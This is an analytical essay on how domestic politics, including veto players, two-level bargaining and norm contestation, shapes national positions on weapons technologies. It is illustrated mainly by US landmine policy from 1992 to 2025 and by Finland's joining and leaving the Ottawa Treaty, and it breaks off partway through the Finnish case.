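# How domestic politics changes a country's position on new technologies, from landmines to frontier AI

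## How a country comes to hold a position on a new technology

A country's national position on a technology is what the state says about it, what it does with it and what binding commitments it makes about it. Governments have had to take positions on landmines, armed drones, cyber operations, engineered pathogens and, more recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a democracy, no single office decides the country's position. Presidents, legislatures, courts, armed forces, companies and campaigners want different things, and they argue through budgets, lawsuits and hearings as well as elections. This open dispute over what the country's position should be is called domestic contestation. It can make the position stricter or looser, and a country may move in both directions within a few years.

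Much of the dispute is about norms, which are shared expectations about how states ought to behave, whether or not a treaty contains them. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". They suggest looking for people justifying themselves as evidence that a norm exists. American officials, for example, took trouble to explain why they had to keep landmines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do without a norm against mines. A country can therefore recognise a norm and hold a position that departs from it.

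### The four layers of a position

Most positions have more than one layer, and the layers differ in who can undo them.

A declaration is a public statement of what a state believes or intends, and a state can easily make or drop one. President Truman at first backed a multilateral commission to control and perhaps eliminate nuclear weapons, but American policy moved far from that idea over the next two decades, as Lantis recounts in *Arms and Influence*, a 2016 book on American technology and international norms.

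An executive rule is a policy that a president or ministry sets and a successor can cancel without a vote. For example, the Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023, and neither version needed an act of Congress.

Once a legislature has passed a statute, undoing it takes another law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Congress had to pass further acts in the 1950s to restore the exchange.

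A treaty is a commitment to other states. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

These layers need not match. A government can praise a ban without joining it, or stay out of the ban but follow some of its terms through executive policy. Bill Clinton left the United States in roughly the second position on landmines in 1997.

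### Bargaining at two tables

A leader who negotiates abroad also has to negotiate at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game, in which the leader sits at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, and party figures, legislators, government agencies and interest groups sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

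Putnam separates the bargaining between negotiators from the decision at home on whether to accept the result. He calls that decision ratification, a term he uses for a vote in the Senate and for any other process, formal or informal, needed to endorse the deal or carry it out. In 1930, for instance, the prevailing reading of the Meiji Constitution gave the Japanese military a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

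Putnam's central term is the win-set, the range of international agreements that everyone whose approval is needed at home would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Those who ratify a deal choose between it and no deal, which usually means the status quo, so people who are comfortable with the status quo are the hardest to win over. Putnam therefore expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets and make fewer agreements.

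A small win-set, meaning that few possible agreements would be approved at home, makes talks more likely to fail, but negotiators can also use it to seek concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state kept warning the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. But foreign governments may doubt an American promise, since 34 senators can block a treaty. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader promises in good faith and then cannot deliver because the deal fails at home.

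Foreign pressure can also influence domestic politics. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus that he privately favoured but would have struggled to enact alone. In Japan and the United States, too, a faction in the government already wanted what foreigners were demanding. Putnam thinks the policies would probably have failed without the summit, though he grants that this is hard to establish. He also acknowledges that foreign pressure can provoke a backlash, particularly when it comes from a country the public regards as an adversary.

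The leader can also veto an agreement. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and the key allies could have accepted those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson refused them.

### Veto players, with a worked example

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a country can change its position. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts one in Greece, where parliament can change the law alone, and three in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must agree unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Change is harder when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. In European Union foreign policy, every member state is a veto player. Badell and Schmitt (2022), in *Contested views?*,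 traced European diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2020 and found that the member states never reached a common foreign policy position.

An invented case shows how much depends on who holds a veto. Every possible rule on some weapon has a strictness score, from 0 for no limits to 100 for a complete ban, and the present rule scores 20. Each actor has an ideal score and accepts any rule at least as close to it as the present rule is. An actor with ideal *i* therefore accepts a rule with score *x* when |*x* − *i*| ≤ |20 − *i*|. If *i* is above 20, the actor accepts every score from 20 to 2*i* − 20.

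| Actor | Ideal score | Distance from the present rule | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 60 | 40 | 20 to 100 |
| Pivotal senator | 35 | 15 | 20 to 50 |
| Military | 25 | 5 | 20 to 30 |

Foreign partners want a rule of at least 40. If the military only advises, a treaty needs the support of the president and the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. Both accept anything from 20 to 50, so a deal is possible between 40 and 50. If the military has a veto, only rules from 20 to 30 are acceptable at home, so no agreement is possible, even though every actor at home would like a stricter rule than the present one. The country could still tighten its own rule to 30 without a treaty.

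Whoever writes the text decides where a deal falls between 40 and 50, a power Tsebelis calls agenda control. A president who can present the others with a finished text will choose 50, the closest score to 60 that the senator will accept. A senator who can dictate terms will choose 40, the closest to 35 that the partners will sign. The same numbers illustrate Putnam's point about small win-sets. If the senator's ideal were 31, the upper limit would fall from 50 to 42, and the partners would have to accept a laxer treaty than they might otherwise have got. If it were 29, the limit would be 38, below the partners' minimum of 40, and the talks would fail.

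Few constitutions give the armed forces a formal veto over treaties, so Tsebelis leaves army officers out of his standard count of veto players, though he says some systems may include them. But if the pivotal senator defers to the generals and will not vote for any treaty they oppose, the senator's range of acceptable treaties becomes the military's, and the result is the same as if the constitution gave the generals a veto. Real disputes also have more than one dimension, and nobody can measure ideal points this precisely. Tsebelis concedes that his framework yields few predictions until one knows what the players want and where the status quo lies.

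The legal form of a measure matters because it determines who can veto it. President Mitterrand of France once refused to sign government ordinances from a right-wing majority. The majority reintroduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is how hard it is to reverse a position once a country has adopted it. Suppose the treaty settles at 45, and any later change again needs both the president and the senator. By the same arithmetic, the president now accepts 45 to 75 and the senator 25 to 45. Only 45 suits both, so the rule stays. If a new president with an ideal of 10 takes office, this president accepts anything from 0 to 45 and can loosen the rule with the senator's agreement, but only as far as 25. If the 45 had been an executive rule, the new president could have moved it to 10 without the senator.

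How firmly a treaty locks in a country's position depends on who must consent to leaving it, which may be fewer people than consented to joining. The American Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate to join a treaty but does not mention withdrawal. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding whether he needed the Senate's consent. George W. Bush took the country out of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A treaty can therefore be easier for a president to abandon than a statute on the same subject.

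### What each actor can do

Most participants in these disputes have no veto. They use their narrower powers to change what the veto holders want, or to make themselves harder to ignore.

- Legislatures control money, pass statutes and, in many countries, ratify treaties. In 1985 Congress used its control of money to stop the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space. That was a moratorium, a temporary halt to an activity by law or policy. Legislators can also impose a reporting requirement, a legal duty on the executive to tell them or the public what it has done. Some of their power rests on custom. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, recall that in 2013 David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria although the constitution did not oblige him to. He lost the vote, and Britain stayed out.

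- Courts review whether a policy is lawful, and they can order the government to disclose documents. Tsebelis notes that legislators can overturn a court's reading of a statute but not easily its reading of the constitution, and that judges have more freedom when legislators are too divided to respond. On national security, however, American courts often decline to decide. Standing requires plaintiffs to show that the policy injured them in particular. The political question doctrine leaves certain decisions to the elected branches. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep out evidence whose release would endanger the country. People who sued over American drone strikes ran into obstacles of this kind.

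- Militaries supply expert advice on what a weapon does and what would replace it, and few civilians can check it. Congressional committees can ask senior officers for their personal professional opinion, which may differ from the president's, and retired officers can dissent in public. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue tends to hold the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks the Pentagon cared most about sea lanes, while the Interior Department cared most about mining the seabed. A government that lets each agency write the position on its own issue will probably end up with a package that no other country can accept.

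- Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) gather evidence, bring lawsuits and build coalitions abroad, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that against powerful states they can rarely coerce and have to persuade. Sometimes they persuade by supplying the words. The British group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and Badell and Schmitt credit it with getting the talks past a deadlock over how to define autonomy. France objected that "meaningful" was too imprecise. Germany, in the chair, reported the idea as "appropriate human judgment and involvement".

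- Companies know what a technology can do and what a rule would cost them. They can lobby, sue or refuse to supply. Putnam expects those who bear concentrated costs or benefits to have special influence over ratification, and he notes that one multinational may have the ear of both governments in the same negotiation.

### Three accounts of how norms change

The worked example takes each actor's ideal position as given. Scholars of norms try to explain why ideal positions change, and they disagree about where the change begins.

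Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. The tipping point comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, rarely before about a third of all states have done so. Some states matter more, such as producers of the weapon in question. The norm then cascades, as other governments adopt it to gain legitimacy or esteem, or to conform. In the last stage, internalisation, compliance becomes automatic and people stop debating the norm.

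Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that domestic influence is strongest early in a norm's life and lessens once international institutions have taken the norm up. Their best evidence is women's suffrage. Up to 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, and it took more than eighty years for twenty states to do so. In the next twenty years some 48 countries followed, some of them with no domestic pressure at all. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that nobody had explained in theory why tipping happens. Voting rights are also very different from weapons, because giving up a weapon may weaken a country militarily.

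Antje Wiener, a scholar of international relations, doubts that norms settle in this way. In *A Theory of Contestation* (2017), she distinguishes reactive contestation, in which people object to a norm or refuse to carry it out, from proactive contestation, in which they argue critically over what it should mean. She expects argument to continue for as long as people from different backgrounds have to apply the same words, and she thinks it makes a norm more legitimate if those affected can regularly take part. Orchard and Wiener criticize the life cycle for assuming that a norm's meaning stays fixed once institutions adopt it, and for letting domestic actors drop out. The criticism about domestic actors is slightly unfair, since Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that domestic influence lessens, not that it disappears, but their account does little to explain why a country changes its mind late.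 Orchard and Wiener also include "antipreneurs", who defend the existing order against a new norm, and saboteurs, who undermine a norm that already exists.

The European argument over autonomous weapons fits Wiener's account fairly well. Badell and Schmitt found that member states agreed on the need to respect the laws of war and maintain human control. They disagreed on whether those principles called for a binding treaty or something softer, and some did not want the EU's diplomatic service to speak for them.

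Lantis begins with leaders, and most of his cases concern a powerful state that has acquired a new capability. In his first stage, officials recognise what he calls a "techno-normative dilemma", a conflict between what the technology makes possible and what an existing norm permits. In the second, they redefine the country's commitments in debate at home. In the third, they go to multilateral bodies, contest the old norm and try to replace it. One of his cases is armed drones and the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries. He finds that American leaders had some success in that case and in building a nuclear order with different rules for different states, but less with controls on sensitive nuclear exports or a code of conduct for outer space. His evidence is largely American, so it offers little insight into how a smaller country, which cannot hope to rewrite a norm for everyone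 else, comes to abandon one.

His order of events is also questionable. *Shifting International Security Norms* (2017), a review essay, describes norm-making as a winding, fluid process without distinct stages, and in Putnam's account of Bonn, foreign bargaining and domestic redefinition happen at the same time.

The practical disagreement is over what happens after most states have accepted a norm. On the life-cycle account, a country should by then comply without much domestic lobbying, and domestic politics should matter less each year. Wiener and Lantis both expect the argument to reopen, Wiener because people never stop interpreting the norm, and Lantis because a new capability gives leaders a reason to revisit it. If a country loosens its rules long after a norm has spread because its own parties or generals have changed their minds, that is evidence for Wiener and Lantis.

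Loosening a rule should count as a change in position just as much as tightening one. Tsebelis treats any departure from the status quo as a change, and whether observers welcome stability depends on whether they like the status quo. Loosening and tightening both have to get past the same veto players and legal layers. Officials who relax a rule often appeal to norms too, such as a duty to protect their soldiers or stand by an ally. As Finnemore and Sikkink remark, there are no bad norms in the eyes of those who promote them. Studying only tightening would also make every rule look durable, because we can see whether a rule is locked in only when somebody tries to undo it.

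## The United States and the landmine ban, 1992 to 2026

The United States was the first country to call for an end to anti-personnel landmines, but it has never joined the treaty that bans them. Since 2004, four presidents have announced five landmine policies, each of which reversed part of the policy left by a president of the other party.

### The weapon and the treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, comes near it or trips its wire. Nobody aims or fires it, so it kills a farmer as readily as a soldier, and an ordinary one stays dangerous long after the armies have left. In the 1990s the cheapest mines cost about $3 to buy and $300 to $1,000 each to clear, according to *Landmines*, a 1998 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators.

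The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Members must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and assist victims. A country cannot attach reservations when it joins, and a country at war cannot leave until the war ends (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Anti-tank mines remain lawful, and so do mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

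The American argument depends on a distinction that the treaty does not make, between persistent and non-persistent mines. A persistent mine, called "dumb" in the 1990s, stays live until someone triggers or removes it. A non-persistent or "smart" mine has a timer that blows it up after a set period, which on American scatterable mines was four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery that powers the fuse runs down and the mine stops working. The Pentagon has long held that smart mines do not cause the humanitarian problem, which campaigners have long disputed.

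### Leahy, Clinton and the campaigners

Between 1969 and 1992 the United States exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries. In October 1992 Congress imposed a one-year moratorium on exports. Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, championed the moratorium, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law. Congress renewed it several times. It cost American manufacturers very little, since the State Department had licensed only $980,000 worth of commercial landmine exports in the previous ten years.

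The pressure for a full ban came from outside government. In 1991 a handful of NGOs began what became the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which by mid-1997 had more than 1,000 member groups in 54 countries. Wurst, in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, attributed the campaign's success to framing mines as a humanitarian disaster as well as a disarmament issue, which brought in people who had never worked on arms control. Human Rights Watch, one of the founders, also named 47 American companies that had helped to make mines and asked them to stop. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused and the rest did not reply. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

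Bill Clinton told the United Nations in September 1994 that he wanted the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines, but he set no deadline. In May 1996 he ordered American forces to stop using dumb mines, which do not self-destruct, everywhere except Korea and to destroy most of the stock. The Army had destroyed 3.3 million by the end of June 1998. But he kept the right to use smart mines until an international agreement banned them.

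Congress had already gone further with a law of February 1996 that imposed a one-year moratorium on American forces' use of anti-personnel mines, starting in February 1999. The law exempted marked and monitored minefields along international borders and in demilitarised zones. The Army objected that three of its main scatterable systems packed anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together, so it could not use one type without the other. One Army officer estimated that the military would lose two-thirds of its scatterable anti-tank capability under the law.

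### The generals and the refusal at Oslo

In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched negotiations on a complete ban, with a treaty to be ready for signature by December 1997. Clinton's officials preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, because Russia, China and other large producers were members. But its 61 members decided by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. By June 1997 they had only appointed a coordinator to consult on whether to negotiate, and they could agree on that only after the Syrian delegate left the room. That month 97 governments, including 13 of NATO's 16 members, met in Brussels and promised to finish a treaty within the year.

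Clinton faced pressure at home from retired officers and from both parties in Congress. In April 1996 fifteen retired generals and admirals wrote to him in favour of a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In June 1997, 164 members of the House urged Clinton to join the Canadian process. In the Senate, Leahy and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, had 57 co-sponsors for a bill to end new deployments of anti-personnel mines from January 2000.

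The Pentagon was slow to respond. On 10 July 1997 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of every service and all the commanders of the major combat commands sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a joint letter opposing a ban on use. They argued that smart mines posed no humanitarian threat, that a smaller army needed them more than the old one had, and that the United States should keep them until all nations gave them up. Pentagon officials also attacked the draft treaty's definition of a mine, which covered anything "designed" to be exploded by a person, not just anything "primarily" designed for that. By their count, it would cover 35 weapon systems, some of them unrelated to landmines. On 11 September another 24 retired generals and admirals wrote to Clinton, this time urging him not to sign.

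By then American negotiators were in Oslo, where governments were settling the final text. They asked for five changes:

- an exception for Korea;
- a definition that would allow anti-personnel mines in mixed anti-tank systems;
- a delay of several years before a country had to comply;
- stronger verification;
- an easier right to withdraw.

The conference could amend the draft only by a two-thirds majority, and most of the governments there already wanted a total ban. Williams had said that the treaty should come "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes". In Putnam's two-level game, a country with a small win-set can sometimes get concessions because its partners need its signature, but these partners had decided that they could do without the American one.

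Clinton announced on 17 September 1997 that he would not sign the treaty, because the safety of American troops was "a line that I simply cannot cross". He told the Pentagon to find replacements so that it could stop using any anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. To help with the search he appointed David Jones, one of the fifteen who had written to him in favour of a ban.

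The chiefs had something close to a veto, though no law gave them one. Joining the treaty would have taken 67 Senate votes. The Leahy-Hagel bill had fewer supporters than that, even though it exempted Korea and the treaty did not. Some of its co-sponsors would presumably have refused to support a treaty without the exemption, particularly after a unanimous letter from the serving command. Wurst thought the Defense Department was the only major obstacle. Clinton may also have agreed with the chiefs on the merits, and his public statements don't show how much that, rather than their political influence, shaped his decision.

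### How good was the military case?

Anti-personnel mines stop infantry from clearing a path through anti-tank mines. They also push an attacker onto ground that artillery can hit, and let a small force hold a long front. A classified Joint Chiefs report of September 1997 reportedly found that American casualties would rise by 15 to 35 percent without the mines, depending on the theatre. In Army simulations and exercises, forces with advanced mines lost fewer soldiers and inflicted more casualties, by a factor of two.

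These figures all came from the armed forces' own models, and outsiders could not check the classified ones. The Army's exercises also produced evidence in favor of a ban. At Fort Irwin in California in 1997, friendly mines caused 45 simulated casualties, 23 of them when a unit drove across a minefield that its own aircraft had just laid. Commanders had also worried about this in combat. American forces scattered 117,634 smart mines over Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and congressional investigators later found that commanders had been reluctant to use them because the mines hampered their own movement and could kill their own troops. So far as officials have disclosed, American forces have used only one anti-personnel mine since, in Afghanistan in 2002. That suggests the mines were dispensable in those wars, but it is weaker evidence about a defensive war against a large army, which the chiefs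 had in mind.

Retired officers were divided, with 15 signing one letter and 24 the other, so their opinions do not settle the matter. One point in favor of those who opposed mines is that they included former commanders of American forces in Korea, where the Pentagon said it needed mines most. A study for the Red Cross, endorsed by 55 former military personnel from 19 countries, called the value of anti-personnel mines "questionable". But Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general, wrote that mines had saved his life in the Korean War.

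In 1998 the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs estimated that replacing the mines in Korea would take 17,000 more troops. A campaign group had argued the year before that mines would make only a marginal difference to the outcome of a North Korean invasion. South Korean forces, however, have been responsible for the minefields in and near the demilitarised zone since October 1991, according to *United States* by Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the international campaign against landmines.

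The American argument has shifted from needing the mines to needing to work with South Korea, which has them. In wartime an American general would command South Korean troops, and the treaty forbids members to assist anyone who uses mines. A State Department official gave this as the obstacle in 2022. This argument is better than the earlier one because it would hold even if the mines were useless. It would no longer apply if South Korea gave up its mines or the two countries changed their command arrangements, and neither change depends on American weapons research.

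The Army told Congress in 1998 that its mines self-destructed 99.9999 percent of the time, and that every one had done so in 32,000 tests. That is too few tests to support the figure. If *n* tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which for 32,000 tests is roughly one in 10,700. To show a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the Army would have needed about three million tests without a failure.

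| Assumed failure rate | Failed mines among the 117,634 scattered in 1991 |
|---|---|
| One in a million, the Army's figure | 0 (expected number 0.1) |
| One in 10,700, the most that the tests leave plausible | about 11 |
| One in 1,000 | about 118 |

Even at the worst of these rates, the Pentagon is right that the timer greatly reduces the long-term danger compared with persistent mines. But the tests apply to mines in good condition. Human Rights Watch points out that failures become more common as a mine ages, though it gives no rate, and the United States last made anti-personnel mines in 1997. A mine that has failed and gone dead looks the same as a live one, so deminers must treat it as live, and clearance costs as much as before. The timer also does not protect a civilian who enters the field while the mines are still active.

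### The bargain of 1998

The moratorium on use was still due to begin in February 1999. In May 1998 the Pentagon's leaders asked the Senate for relief from it, because they expected no replacement for the mines before 2003. On 15 May the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote to Leahy that the United States would sign the Ottawa Treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon had found "suitable alternatives" by then to both anti-personnel mines and the mixed systems. In exchange, Leahy agreed to support repeal of the moratorium (Leklem 1998, *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First*).

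Leahy said that a commitment to the treaty mattered more than a one-year moratorium, and that "there is no longer any doubt that we will sign". The moratorium never took effect. In February 2004 George W. Bush's administration rejected the treaty and dropped the goal of joining it.

Leahy had given up a statute in return for a letter. Repealing the statute would have taken a vote in both chambers, while the next president could ignore the letter, and even Clinton could have escaped it by finding that no alternative was suitable. But Leahy might well have lost the moratorium anyway and got nothing for it. It was to last only one year, the chiefs were lobbying for repeal, and the House had already passed a measure that would require the defence secretary to certify that a ban did not harm combat capability.

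Some senators resisted going further. In July 1998 the Foreign Relations Committee approved the Amended Mines Protocol, which is weaker than the Ottawa Treaty. It allows smart mines and permits hand-laid dumb ones inside marked and monitored minefields. The committee wanted an assurance that the president would not put the Ottawa Treaty into effect without the Senate's consent. The United States joined the protocol, which remains its main treaty commitment on mines.

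### Five policies since 2004

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) sets out the first four of these policies. The fifth is in a December 2025 memo from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2025).

| Policy | Where American forces may use anti-personnel mines | Types | Who approves use | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Bush | Non-persistent: no geographic limit. Persistent: Korea only, until 2010 | Both until 2010, then non-persistent only | Not stated | Presidential policy, which the State Department announced |
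| 2014, Obama | Korean Peninsula only | Existing stock, no new production | Nobody outside Korea; not stated for Korea | Announcements in June and September 2014, then Presidential Policy Directive 37 in 2016 |
| 2020, Trump | Anywhere | Non-persistent only | Combatant commanders | Presidential decision cancelling directive 37, and a Pentagon memo |
| 2022, Biden | Korean Peninsula only | Existing stock, no new production | Nobody outside Korea; not stated for Korea | National Security Memorandum 17, and a Pentagon policy of March 2023 |
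| December 2025, Trump | Anywhere | Non-persistent only | Combatant commanders, who then notify the secretary | Presidential cancellation of memorandum 17, and an interim Pentagon policy |

Combatant commanders are the senior officers who run American operations in a region such as Europe or the Pacific. The executive branch set all five policies, and Congress voted on none of them.

In 2020 more than 100 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to protest against Trump's new landmine policy, and Joe Biden, then a candidate, called it "reckless". Biden's officials disagreed with one another at first. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* records that in April 2021 a Pentagon spokesman called anti-personnel mines vital, and that two days later the ambassador to the United Nations said Biden meant to reverse Trump's policy. The reversal took another fourteen months.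 The senior Republicans on the armed services and foreign affairs committees then wrote to complain, asking how commanders could obtain waivers and whether Russia or China had taken any step towards joining the treaty.

Bush's policy is harder to classify than the others. He abandoned the treaty, but he also promised to give up persistent ("dumb") mines everywhere, including Korea, after 2010. Trump kept that promise in 2020 and again in 2025. Presidents of both parties have thus held to the position on dumb mines that the United States adopted in the 1990s, and the reversals concern smart mines and the treaty. Smart mines are also the type the American military still had in large numbers.

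The reversals of 2020 and 2025 came more than twenty years after most states had accepted the ban. That fits Wiener and Lantis, who expect accepted norms to be disputed again, better than it fits the life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink described. It is only limited support for Wiener and Lantis, because the United States had never fully accepted the ban.

### The mines sent to Ukraine

On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would give Ukraine non-persistent anti-personnel mines, and on 2 December it announced a second delivery. These were the first American transfers of anti-personnel mines in more than thirty years. Officials told campaigners that the first package held three types, including an artillery shell that scatters 36 mines. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that the Russians were now sending infantry ahead of their vehicles and that Ukraine needed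 something to slow them down (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*).

Biden's own 2022 policy barred the United States from transferring mines or helping anyone outside Korea do what the treaty prohibits. Ukraine, a member since 2005, could not leave the treaty while at war, so it broke the treaty by accepting American mines. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. Members of parliament in Estonia and Finland cited the American decision to send the mines when they proposed leaving the treaty. Both countries have since left, as have Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

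The American legal position is less clear. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described the transfers as "a limited exception to the Administration's continuing landmine policy". His statement addressed the executive policy but not Leahy's export moratorium, which was a statute. The mines in the second package came from existing military stocks under presidential drawdown authority, a power to send equipment abroad quickly, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in Defence Leaders' *US Sends Anti-Personnel Landmines To Ukraine To Stem Russian Advances* (2024). That authority does not explain how a president could ship the mines if Congress had forbidden it.

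Biden was most likely able to transfer the mines because Congress no longer prohibited exports by 2024. The latest renewal of the moratorium that Human Rights Watch and Landmine Monitor cite dates from December 2007 and ran until 2014. Human Rights Watch analyzed the legal consequences of the transfers in detail and accused Biden of violating his own policy, but not of breaking an American statute. However, Landmine Monitor wrote in 2022 that American law still prohibited exports. If the statute had lapsed, the export ban had been only a policy for ten years, and Biden could make an exception on his own authority.

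### The memo of 2 December 2025

A year later Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of war, signed a memo reporting that the president had cancelled Biden's policy. Hegseth cancelled the Pentagon rules that implemented it and ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. He had already decided everything but the details, because the same memo listed the recommendations he expected. The new policy would have no geographic limits, would let combatant commanders decide on use, and would restrict the destruction of stocks to mines that were "inoperable or unsafe".

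An interim policy attached to the memo took effect at once, and several of its terms are stricter than the headline suggests. American forces may use, develop and buy only non-persistent mines, apart from a few persistent ones for training deminers. Every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. The Amended Mines Protocol does not require this of mines that soldiers lay by hand, but the policy does. Commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".

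The controls on that authority are light. A commander must tell the secretary "as soon as practicable" after authorising use, so civilian leaders may learn of the decision only afterwards. The interim policy does not require anyone to inform Congress. On exports, Hegseth wrote that the department would not seek to transfer mines "except as provided for under U.S. law", which is a weak limit if the moratorium has lapsed.

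The promise not to use persistent mines appears in the interim policy but not in Hegseth's list of what the final policy should contain. He did require it to comply with international law, but the protocol still allows hand-laid persistent mines in marked and monitored fields. A later policy could therefore bring them back without breaking a treaty. Nothing in the memo suggests that Hegseth plans to do this.

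No final policy appears to have become public by early December 2026, nine months after the deadline. The interim rules stay in force until the secretary signs a replacement, so they presumably still apply, though the Pentagon could have adopted a new policy without announcing it. The December memo became known only when the *Washington Post* reported on it on 19 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

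### Did statutes last longer than policies?

CNA (2024), an American research organisation, argues that a president can drop a policy more easily than a treaty, though it concedes that a president might abandon a treaty too. The history of US landmine policies supports the first point. Obama's policy lasted less than six years, Trump's first less than two and a half, and Biden's less than three and a half. A president of the other party ended each one.

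Congress passed two moratoria on anti-personnel mines, one on exports and one on use, and the one on use ended before it took effect. The United States exported no anti-personnel mines from 1992 until 2024, but this is weak evidence that the export moratorium worked, because hardly anyone wanted to export mines while it was in force and it had probably lapsed by the end of that period. The Pentagon fought the moratorium on use, which would have changed its war plans, but not the one on exports. Both laws also had expiry dates. A law with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing, so its supporters have to win again at every renewal, unlike the rule in the worked example, which stayed where it was until everyone with a veto agreed to move it.

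The ageing of the stockpile may prove a stronger constraint than either statute. The batteries in American mines last about 36 years, and in 2014 Obama's officials decided not to replace them. The Pentagon expected the remaining three million or so mines to be unusable by the early 2030s, and Human Rights Watch estimates that restarting production would take several years. Hegseth has stopped the destruction of working mines and allowed the services to develop and buy new ones, but the old batteries will still expire. The Pentagon would need money from Congress to buy enough new mines to replace the stock, which would give legislators a vote on landmines that they did not have on any of the five policies.

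## Why Finland joined the landmine ban and then left it

Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and a conscript army to defend it. That is largely why it stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty in 1997, when the other members of the European Union signed. In 2011 its politicians overruled the armed forces and voted to join. In 2025 a larger majority voted to leave, this time on the armed forces' advice, and the exit took effect in January 2026.

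### Joining against military advice

Finnish planners counted on mines to slow an invader in thinly populated areas with few roads. A defence ministry working group judged that, apart from anti-vehicle mines, the army had no other weapon in large enough numbers that could stop a mechanised attack as effectively. Juha Mäenpää of the nationalist Finns Party read that finding aloud in the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, on 19 June 2025, according to its minutes, *Pöytäkirja PTK 70/2025 vp* (2025).

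Staying outside the treaty also conflicted with Finland's image of itself as a champion of arms control and humanitarian law, especially since it had joined nearly every other treaty on conventional weapons. The government committed to joining in a September 2004 policy report, and parliament approved accession in November 2011 by 110 votes to 47. *Ottawan sopimuksesta irtaantuminen ei ole läpihuutojuttu*, an article in the Centre Party's newspaper Suomenmaa, records that all six governing parties voted in favour, from the conservative National Coalition to the Left Alliance. The Finns Party and 11 Centre members voted against. Finland joined late and partly for its standing abroad, which fits the norm cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink described.

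The Defence Forces had advised against giving up mines. Ministers promised them other weapons to do the same work, and Finland destroyed about a million mines. By the ministries' own account, the government kept that promise. In May 2023, fifteen months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, officials wrote a memo for the parties negotiating a new coalition. They listed the replacements as heavy rocket launchers, drones and directional charges, which spray fragments towards an attacker. The officials advised against leaving the treaty and said the Defence Forces did not regard mines as critical or necessary.

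### How the advice changed

Petteri Orpo's right-wing government, which included the Finns Party, took office in June 2023. Defence minister Antti Häkkänen ordered a study of mines from the Defence Forces. Ilmari Käihkö, a military science researcher, complained that the Defence Forces had prepared the study without parliament's knowledge. He noted that their commander, General Janne Jaakkola, spoke out on mines just as the government was finishing its defence report of December 2024. Käihkö's statement is among the evidence in the report by the Finnish parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, *Valiokunnan mietintö UaVM 4/2025 vp* (2025).

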